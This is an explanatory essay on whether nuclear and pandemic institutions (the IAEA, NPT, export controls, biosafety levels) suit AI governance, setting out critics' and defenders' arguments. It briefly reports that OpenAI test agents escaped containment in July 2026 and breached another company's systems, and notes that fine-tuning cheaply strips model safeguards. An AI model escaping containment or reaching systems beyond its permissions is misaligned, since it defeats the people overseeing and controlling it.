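# Nuclear and Pandemic Models for Governing AI: Where They Fit and Where They Mislead

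## What the nuclear and pandemic models are, and who wants to apply them to AI

A governance model, or template, is an existing set of institutions, rules and habits that people use as a pattern for governing something new. Two templates come up often in debates over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One, from nuclear weapons, consists of treaties, inspectors, export controls and state secrecy. The other, from infectious disease, consists of outbreak reporting, graded laboratory precautions and the review of risky experiments. Heads of government, company founders, UN officials and advisers to the US Congress have all proposed AI institutions based on one or the other, mostly since 2023.

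Critics reply that governments designed this machinery for scarce material in state hands, or for natural pathogens. A borrowed template can do harm of its own if it points attention, law or money at the wrong thing, and "misfit risk" is a convenient name for that harm. (The word "model" has a second meaning in this field. An AI model is a trained computer system, and has nothing to do with a pattern for institutions.)

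### The nuclear model

The oldest part of the nuclear model is the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs in 1945, run by the US Army with British and Canadian help. It is the standard example of a crash programme, in which a state directs, heavily funds and often hides an effort to build a technology before a rival does.

The secrecy continued after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government ownership of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require. It also created a class of secrets, Restricted Data, for information about bomb design and the production of fissile material. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it counts as secret from the moment it exists, before any official has looked at it.

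The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. It helps states use nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming, and it checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, combine accounts of the material with inspections that test the accounts. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, describes both kinds of work in *The UN should stop trying to be everything to everyone*, published in the Hindustan Times. He cites work with more than 100 countries on access to radiotherapy, and a visit to Deir ez-Zor in Syria, a site that the agency had judged very likely to have been a secret reactor. The agency has no force of its own, but if its board finds a state in breach, it can report the case to the UN Security Council.

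The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, ties these parts together in a bargain. Five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept their arsenals and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA safeguards in exchange for keeping a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Nearly every state has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

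Supplier controls came last, after India set off a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The exporting states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which materials and equipment they will sell, and on what conditions. The group has common guidelines but is not based on a treaty.

### The pandemic model

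The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, founded in 1948, is at the centre of the pandemic model. Under its International Health Regulations, governments must notify the WHO of outbreaks that could become an international emergency, so that other countries can prepare. The WHO depends heavily on what governments tell it, though it can also pick up unofficial reports and ask the government concerned to confirm them. It has no equivalent of the IAEA's routine inspections.

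Biosafety levels are four sets of laboratory precautions that grow stricter with the danger of the organism being handled. Funders and committees also review experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, such as work that helps an influenza strain spread between mammals. The US government stopped funding some of this research in 2014 and resumed in 2017 under a new review procedure.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectorate. Diplomats spent years on a verification protocol, and the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

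Unlike the nuclear strands, these never grew into one system. Reporting outbreaks to the World Health Organization and handling viruses safely in a laboratory address different problems under different authorities, and the arms treaty has little to do with either. "The pandemic model" is therefore a loose label, and people who use it may mean only one strand.

### How a frontier model is made, and why a copy is not like uranium

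Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The label comes from a July 2023 white paper. Some of its writers explain in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that they meant highly capable models that could also have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety and global security. Their examples included helping people acquire weapons of mass destruction and evading human control.

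To make such a model, a developer first gathers a huge amount of text, computer code and images. Software then feeds this data to a neural network, a mathematical function with billions, sometimes trillions, of adjustable numbers. The network predicts the next fragment of text, and the software measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of fragments. Later rounds of training steer the system towards following instructions, solving problems and refusing certain requests.

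The arithmetic involved is called compute, a word people also use for the chips that do it. Developers measure compute in operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

Training an AI model produces its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the finished model. Anyone with a copy can run the model. A few private firms make most of the leading systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known in the United States, and their rivals include DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France. Unlike the wartime bomb laboratories, which belonged to the state, these firms belong to founders, investors and shareholders, and governments deal with them as customers and regulators.

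If someone steals a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, the owner's inventory is a kilogram short, and making another kilogram requires mining more ore and enriching it in a specialised plant. An AI model's weights, however, are a file that can be copied. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, the copy works just as well, and making ten more costs almost nothing.

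Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once weights leave a provider's control, recall is impossible, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still shut off access, including when a government tells it to. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every user for 18 days.

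Scarcity still applies to chips. Large models run only on expensive chips, and training a new model takes far more of them than running an existing one. Many people who find the nuclear comparison useful therefore treat chips, rather than model weights, as the counterpart of uranium.

### Who proposed what, and when

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has revised the rules repeatedly since. This was an early borrowing from the nuclear model, though there was little talk of nuclear precedent. The restrictions resemble nuclear supplier controls, except that one government imposed them on its own.

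The comparison reached a wide public in May 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short post on governing "superintelligence", meaning systems well beyond human-level AI. They thought superintelligence projects would probably need something like an IAEA eventually. An international authority would inspect systems above a certain threshold of capability or compute, require audits and test compliance with safety standards. Companies and open-source projects could develop systems below the threshold without this oversight. Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

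António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters in June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, and added that only member states could create one. Speaking to the Security Council a month later, he also cited the international bodies for civil aviation and climate science as models.

The biosafety model entered AI governance through company policy. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy built around "AI Safety Levels", which it based loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. The more dangerous the capabilities a model shows in testing, the stricter the precautions. Unlike a laboratory, Anthropic sets its own levels and can change them.

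In 2024 the Manhattan Project became a model for proposals on AI policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a long essay that June that the US government would end up running the decisive AI effort itself, and that the companies should already be guarding weights and research findings as state secrets. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme its first recommendation. The programme's goal was to be first to reach artificial general intelligence, which the commission defined as systems that equal or surpass people across all cognitive domains. The commission suggested multi-year federal contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority rating for AI in defence supply, measures that resemble the 1942 project less than the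 name implies.

By the autumn of 2026 the IAEA comparison had reached heads of government. It had gained some urgency in July, when agents under test at OpenAI escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AFP published *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) on 16 September. Five days later the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal at the UN.

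Its official text is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

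The call proposes only to "explore" an institution, which it describes in outline. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call binds nobody, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. The text does not mention the IAEA. Støre made that comparison in remarks that Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported. The call does resemble the NPT bargain in one respect, because the signatories pair oversight with a promise that countries in every region should have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

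Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were among the countries represented. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, were not, and neither were Britain and France. The sponsors had not decided where to place such a body. According to Politico, as relayed in DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Stubb preferred something like the IAEA within the UN but wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it carried the UN's name, while Støre hoped that the G7 and G20 would take the matter up. Guterres welcomed the appeal the same day, as Asianet Newsable reported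 in *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*.

Others were unpersuaded, for different reasons. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy thought an IAEA for AI unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. The IAEA's own head had opposed global control of AI in a July interview with the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that politicians are losing control of the firms, not of a technology. He adds that a treaty would take years, while the EU and the US could enforce existing law against those firms now.

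France held its own meeting on 9 November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and lists the Finnish-Norwegian appeal as part of the groundwork. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut down their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the Élysée's announcement included no timetable or penalties. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA says the text lacks teeth. Unlike the Paris Call, the Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding, though it has no inspectors.

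Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for AI risk with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He did not specify what form that oversight should take. China has been building a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters planned for Shanghai. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iran's delegates asked for an ethics department and for affordable access to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Those requests resemble the IAEA's work of spreading nuclear technology more than its inspections.

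The table pairs parts of the nuclear and pandemic models with the AI proposals that copy or resemble them. Sometimes observers, rather than the proposers, draw the comparison. For example, the leaders who asked for shared incident reports did not cite the WHO.

| Part of the older model | AI proposal on the same pattern |
|---|---|
| NPT bargain | Oversight paired with wider access to expertise and evaluation (Finland and Norway, 2026) |
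| IAEA | An international authority to inspect or verify frontier AI (OpenAI's founders and Guterres, 2023; Støre and Stubb, 2026) |
| Supplier controls | Limits on exports of advanced AI chips (United States, from 2022) |
| Atomic secrecy | Weights and research findings guarded as state secrets (Aschenbrenner, 2024) |
| Manhattan Project | A federal programme to reach artificial general intelligence first (US-China commission, 2024) |
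| Outbreak notification | Shared reports of serious AI incidents (Finland and Norway, 2026) |
| Biosafety levels | AI Safety Levels (Anthropic, 2023) |
| Review of dangerous research | Mandatory tests and independent evaluation before release (Finland and Norway, 2026) |

There are roughly three views on applying these models to AI. Some people think the nuclear model does not fit, because private firms build AI and anyone with a model's file can copy it. Defenders of the older institutions answer that governments can adapt them, and that some inputs to AI, especially chips, may be easier to control than uranium. Others think aviation, product safety and technical standards offer better models, because regulators in those fields have long experience with private companies selling useful products that sometimes kill people.

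## The case that the nuclear model does not fit AI

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is the most systematic version of the critics' case. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, wrote it in response to people like Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. When an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he feared ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the first atomic bombs, he cited the IAEA as a guide for AI.

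Kahn and Horowitz think AI differs from nuclear technology in how widely it applies, whether anyone can keep others from getting its ingredients, and how its strategic value grows.

### Three differences

Nuclear fission has few uses, whereas companies and governments can apply AI to nearly anything. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the use that matters most in relations between states is the bomb. Kahn and Horowitz expect commercial products, and military software such as decision-support tools, to be far more common than AI weapons, so they see little sense in starting from weapons control.

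In mid-2025 Kahn and Horowitz took seriously the worry that a model could teach an unskilled person to make a weapon of mass destruction, but they were unsure the danger was real. They added that training more physicists also makes such weapons easier to acquire, and nobody regulates advanced degrees as weapons. This comparison is the weakest step in their essay, because a doctorate takes years and produces one physicist, while anyone with access to a capable model can use it the same day.

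Computer security already offers an example. Michaela Dodge, a US defence analyst, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, also oppose arms control for AI. Yet *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that a single Anthropic model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser.

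The second difference is in excludability, the extent to which someone can keep others from using a resource. Those who hold fissile material can refuse to share it. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, dominates their design, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. Kahn and Horowitz consider this control over supply incomplete and temporary. Smugglers have moved restricted chips into China, Chinese firms have strong reasons to learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of each chip.

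Describing nuclear technology as dependent on scarce raw materials found in a few places overstates its contrast with AI. Many countries have uranium ore, and plutonium is made in reactors. Enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and the skill to run them are scarce, so the nuclear bottleneck is industrial, much like the one in chip manufacturing. A stronger contrast is that every bomb needs its own few kilograms of fissile material, while a trained model can be copied at almost no cost.

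Kahn and Horowitz describe the strategic value of a nuclear weapon as binary, since even a crude, old bomb transforms a country's position. They cite the Israeli and US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a sign of how much the first weapon matters. AI is more like engines or electricity, which become more valuable as they improve, with no single point that separates countries that have the technology from those that don't. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could classify its members by whether they had already tested a weapon, but an AI treaty would have to choose a level of capability, which developers would soon pass.

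Kahn and Horowitz allow that superintelligence might be an exception, because it could give its maker a lasting advantage if anyone built it, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. This exception matters because OpenAI's founders proposed their inspection agency with superintelligence in mind. Someone who accepts the founders' forecast can agree with Kahn and Horowitz about today's models and still want the agency.

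### The cartel argument

The two AI Frontiers contributors conclude from these differences that an export cartel for AI would fail. They call the non-proliferation regime "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials" because it supplies countries that want nuclear energy and refuses those that want weapons. Such a cartel works only if its members control an input that outsiders cannot get elsewhere, and AI has no such input.

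Kahn and Horowitz see some use in export controls as a way to delay rivals. The delay is temporary because a refusal to sell gives rivals a reason to find substitutes, so the government that imposes controls has to decide how to use the time. Kahn and Horowitz add that if freely downloadable models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, fewer states will need large stocks of restricted chips.

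The argument is sound against supplier controls, but it applies to less of the nuclear model than its wording suggests. The Nuclear Suppliers Group fits the description of a cartel well, but the IAEA's inspectors check material that a country already has, whether the country imported it or made it itself.

Denying states nuclear material also explains only part of why more of them don't have the bomb. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of a Foreign Affairs article, lists other reasons. South Korea and Taiwan yielded to American pressure, which came with security guarantees and access to markets. Sweden and Switzerland decided against it because of the cost. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies, and Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes in Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built weapons anyway.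 If pressure and cost largely explain why states held back, an AI regime could still achieve something without complete control of a key input. But pressure and cost influenced governments, and private firms build most frontier AI.

### What other critics add

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis (2023) conclude that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI. They explain that plutonium and highly enriched uranium have distinctive, measurable signatures, so even tiny traces can expose secret work, while software leaves nothing comparable for inspectors to detect.

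Dodge and Hochberg make the same point with the example of a model that drafts a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory". (They say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this example.) They call it a category error to count and cap AI as if it were a class of weapons. Even so, they want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and skilled people for as long as it can, and they cite estimates that such chokepoints last five to ten years. They therefore have more confidence in controlling supply than Kahn and Horowitz do, and object mainly to sharing that control by treaty. Their chief reason is that China would cheat, as Germany did after Versailles and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. That is an argument against arms control in general, including the nuclear treaties.

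Vadim Kozyulin told Lenta.ru that calls for a comprehensive ban are politically understandable but leave open how to verify compliance, which he considers practically impossible. He cites the secrecy of advanced projects, the number of users, the mixture of civil and military purposes, and the ease of building AI into other systems. Nuclear inspectors also faced secrecy and mixed purposes, and they found ways to work despite them. His stronger arguments are the number of users and the spread of AI into other products, which are much newer problems.

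In *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero (2024) argue that AI lacks a line between peaceful and dangerous use. They describe US nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which are built on the idea that a partner can run reactors on supplied fuel without enriching uranium itself. AI has no such civilian version, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. A developer's safeguards don't solve this problem, because users can remove them cheaply by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on new data.

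Klyman and Piliero draw the line between peaceful and military nuclear work too sharply. They say that reprocessing spent fuel has no peaceful purpose, yet France does it to make fuel for its power stations. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises centered on disagreements about where the line was, and that states settled it through long political, legal and technical negotiation. AI negotiators would face the same task without anything as easy to measure as uranium enrichment.

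Ian Stewart's objection concerns politics more than technology. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, wrote that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Fear of a definite threat drove states to build up nuclear safeguards, and he infers that states must agree on what the danger is before they will act together. He also raised the role of private firms and the difficulty of safeguarding something intangible, according to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*

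The evidence has changed since Stewart wrote in June 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped and breached another company's systems. Still, the Foreign Affairs writers whom Digi24 summarises doubt that such incidents will create lasting political pressure, because they have caused no large-scale harm and most people never notice them.

The nuclear precedent is also more complicated than Stewart's lesson suggests. Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Building the IAEA took more than a decade, and several of the people involved thought they could not prevent proliferation. Governments may therefore be able to start building an institution while they still disagree about the danger, though the institution may be weak at first.

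### Three charges

Critics often conflate the complaints that the nuclear model will not work for AI, that it raises false expectations, and that it takes effort away from better measures. Each could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

Whether the nuclear model will work for AI depends on whether mechanisms such as inspection can be applied to it. Afina and Lewis say that inspectors would have nothing to detect, and a defender can answer by naming something that inspectors could count or watch. Listing differences between AI and uranium is not enough to show that the model fails, since any two technologies differ in many ways.

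An AI agency could do some good and still raise false expectations. AI Frontiers' critics fear that the nuclear comparison inflates hopes of controlling the spread of models. Governments might then neglect defences, such as fixing vulnerable software, that they will need if capable models spread anyway. The Foreign Affairs article adds that the comparison makes the nuclear record look better than it was. President Kennedy estimated in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb within a decade. Only nine have it today, but the article attributes this to pressure, cost and luck as well as institutions. Afina and Lewis, who also criticise the nuclear model for AI, by contrast call the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception.

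The nuclear model can also mislead people about the threat itself. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons expresses a similar worry about talk of a new Manhattan Project.

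The objection that the nuclear model wastes effort is the hardest to prove. Kahn and Horowitz write that time spent on an "IAEA for AI" is time lost to more practical measures, and Afina and Lewis say that talk of extinction draws attention from harms that AI already does to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), the political scientist Christopher David LaRoche and the podcast host Ankit Panda argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

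None of them measures how much effort the nuclear comparison has displaced. The European Union brought its AI Act into force in August 2024, more than a year after the comparison became popular, although it had drafted the law earlier. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal calls for tests, incident reports and a new institution. Working on a new institution does not seem to rule out working on tests and reporting, though a small foreign ministry with two or three AI specialists might well have to choose.

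### When a difference matters

A difference between two technologies counts against using an institution built for one to govern the other only if the institution depends on the feature that differs. Applying this test to particular institutions instead of to "the nuclear model" as a whole clarifies much of the dispute.

Consider the accounting at the centre of IAEA safeguards. Over a set period, inspectors compare what a plant should hold with what it does hold:

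missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30. It should have 90. If inspectors measure 82, then 8 kilograms are missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Measurements have errors, so inspectors have to judge whether error could explain the gap, and they use seals and cameras as a second check. All of this depends on theft leaving a gap in the stock.

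The formula cannot detect the copying of a model's weights. If a company starts the month with one file, receives none, ships none and ends with one file, the result is zero, however many times a thief has copied the file. Better inspectors would not help, because copying does not change the quantity they check. The critics are right on this point, and their objection challenges the basis of the institution. It does not automatically apply to chips, because a stolen chip is missing from the inventory.

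The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement passes the test. US and Soviet warships had been shadowing one another so closely that they sometimes collided, and the two governments agreed on rules for keeping their distance and giving warning before dangerous manoeuvres. Klyman and Piliero think states could adapt the duty to warn to cover dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs.

None of Kahn and Horowitz's three differences affects this agreement. It needed no scarce input because it did not limit what either navy could build. It did not matter that warships have many uses, because the rules covered conduct, or that one fleet might be somewhat better than the other. The agreement depended on each government commanding its own ships and being able to see what the other's ships were doing. AI could fail to meet both conditions, since companies run the training and observers can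 learn less from a data centre than from a destroyer at close range. Those would be good objections, but critics would have to argue for them separately. An agreement of this kind would also do less than safeguards. Notice of a training run may prevent a dangerous surprise, but it does not keep a finished model out of the wrong hands.

The ease of copying software can even help a practice borrowed from nuclear policy. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Each side wanted the other's weapons to have them. An equivalent safety method for AI would be very easy to pass on because it would be software or a written technique. The hard part would be choosing what to share, since some methods that make a model more obedient also make it more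 useful to a rival. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), treats some nuclear parallels as irrelevant and others as valuable, and recommends reciprocal risk reduction as a practical place for the great powers to start.

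## The case that nuclear and biosecurity institutions can adapt

Defenders of the nuclear model mostly accept the differences that critics list, but disagree about what follows from them. Some say nuclear history is useful even where AI is unlike nuclear technology. Others would apply the nuclear institutions to chips and data centres.

### Three uses for nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web. She kept works in English that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and that drew explicitly on nuclear technology, strategy or institutions. She excluded works that mentioned the comparison without studying a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only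 proposed extending existing agreements to AI weapons.

The works deal with four subjects: the early years of nuclear technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. The works on domestic rules are the most optimistic. They draw partly on civil nuclear power, where operators must show that a plant's risks stay below a set limit. The law makes operators liable for accidents, often caps that liability and requires insurance. The objection that governments designed nuclear rules for themselves carries less weight here because private companies own many of the reactors they cover. Support for copying the IAEA is weaker. Hatz reports that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, and that several scholars would rather combine functions from different institutions.

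Her main finding is that scholars use the nuclear comparison in three ways that do not require AI to be much like nuclear technology. They borrow concepts from it, learn what to avoid, and consider bolder options than they otherwise would.

Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed from nuclear deterrence when they proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" in 2025. Each great power would deter the others from seizing dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their projects, much as nuclear powers deter attack by threatening to retaliate. Stafford and colleagues combined models of an arms race and a patent race, and found that investment in safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Deterrence may require AI to resemble nuclear weapons more closely than Hatz allows, because a threat to sabotage an AI project works only if rivals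 can detect the project in time.

In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that rivals will see an AI proposal as unfair if it locks in one country's advantage. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, draws a warning from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. He argues that developers should not put off safety research until they are close to powerful AI, because rivals would learn the key ideas and leave them little time for it.

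Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously considered bold plans that would normally have looked naive. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived one of them, international control of the dangerous technology itself, for AI. But a wider range of options is not always better, because nuclear history can also make a new Manhattan Project seem reasonable to people who would otherwise think it extreme.

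Hatz selected works that use the nuclear comparison to give advice, so her review can show how scholars use the comparison but not whether it improves policy. The risk of a poor fit arises mainly when a government copies an institution, and none of the three uses she identifies involves copying one. Kahn and Horowitz could accept all three uses and still reject an IAEA for AI.

### Chips in place of uranium

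In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), posted online in July 2025, University of Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield defends the institutions themselves. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement and an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would develop standards, conduct inspections, and spread access to the technology. Just as NPT members may export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards, members of the chips agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that followed the new agency's rules.

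The plan depends on advanced chips having fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment. Each dual-use item (equipment with both nuclear and other uses) that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three. With fewer sellers, fewer governments have to agree, and a refused buyer has more trouble finding another source. Belfield places the crucial companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He thinks a basic register of advanced AI chips would need reports from only six companies, and estimates that these chips make up roughly one in 400,000 chips, so the burden would fall on a small part of the industry. He and his co-authors warned in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), however, that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate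 power.

The supplier comparison is less exact than it looks. Belfield credits the nuclear figures to a 2019 source that is missing from his reference list. He also writes that "many" steps have so few companies, but the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence wrote "some" in *What role can compute play in AI governance*. Dual-use items include general industrial goods with many makers, such as machine tools and high-strength metals, whereas only a handful of companies sell uranium enrichment commercially. Comparing the step with the fewest suppliers in each chain would show a smaller gap, though it would still suggest that advanced chips are at least as easy to control.

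Even when a few suppliers control a technology, a buyer they refuse can develop its own, as Pakistan did with uranium enrichment from the 1970s. Belfield expects chips to be different because they go out of date so quickly that a country cannot rely on a stockpile for long, which gives exporters new leverage with each generation. He thinks countries outside the alliance are years, if not decades, from making their own equivalents. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates of five to ten years, at the lower end of that range.

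Belfield also responds to the objection that AI is intangible. A finished model is software, he says, but training one takes enormous amounts of hardware and power. He expects that by 2030 a single training run could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. His response holds only if progress keeps depending on ever larger training runs. He acknowledges that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if scaling stalled, algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

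The plan also has political gaps. Belfield wanted to build on national rules that required developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China, whereas the IAEA included both the United States and the Soviet Union from the start. An agency without China might reassure Japan about American companies, but it could not tell Washington what Chinese companies were training.

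### Tools that do not depend on uranium

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), Christina Krawec lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge a country's nuclear programme and looks for an AI equivalent of each. For each one she considers the technical difficulty, the institutions and political backing it would need, and the time it would take. Krawec takes no side on whether to found an IAEA-style agency for AI in the paper, which appeared in the proceedings of an International Association for Safe and Ethical AI conference.

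Many of the tools, including the inventory list, depend on measuring nuclear material. Krawec discusses the list alongside open-source analysis and voluntary reporting, citing those two as examples of tools that do not.

| IAEA tool | Its use at the IAEA | AI version | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source database | Collects news, scientific articles and social media posts about nuclear activity | Public database on models, companies and chip shipments | High: researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
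| Voluntary reporting | Lets states report more than the rules require, and more often | Developers disclose incidents, misuse and outside audits | Medium: companies have to be willing |
| Inventory list | Itemises all the nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low: an agency would need the power to demand it |

The open-source database takes little staff time. Software collects new items twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Each analyst spends five minutes to an hour a day checking entries.

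Krawec rates the tools on how easily they could be set up, not on how well they would catch cheating. The open-source database rates highest, but it can only collect public information. IAEA analysts compare such information with states' declarations and inspectors' findings, whereas analysts of an AI database would have little to compare it with beyond companies' own reports. The inventory list rates low because no agency exists to demand it, even though chips are easy enough to count. The main obstacle for hardware may therefore be political rather than technical.

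People can expose violations that instruments miss. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, recalls that Iranian whistleblowers revealed their country's secret nuclear work, and IAEA inspectors then investigated and found a breach. Defectors also exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could follow up. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites that case as evidence that inspection powers are essential. An employee could similarly report a secret training run, but someone would still need the right to enter the data centre and check.

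### A line that governments had to negotiate

The defenders can also use Röhrlich's point that states had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear work. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, let the country enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent, enough to fuel a power reactor, and limited its stockpile and centrifuges. Negotiators set the limits so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. They had to choose the length of this period, which specialists call the breakout time, because physics doesn't determine how long it should be.

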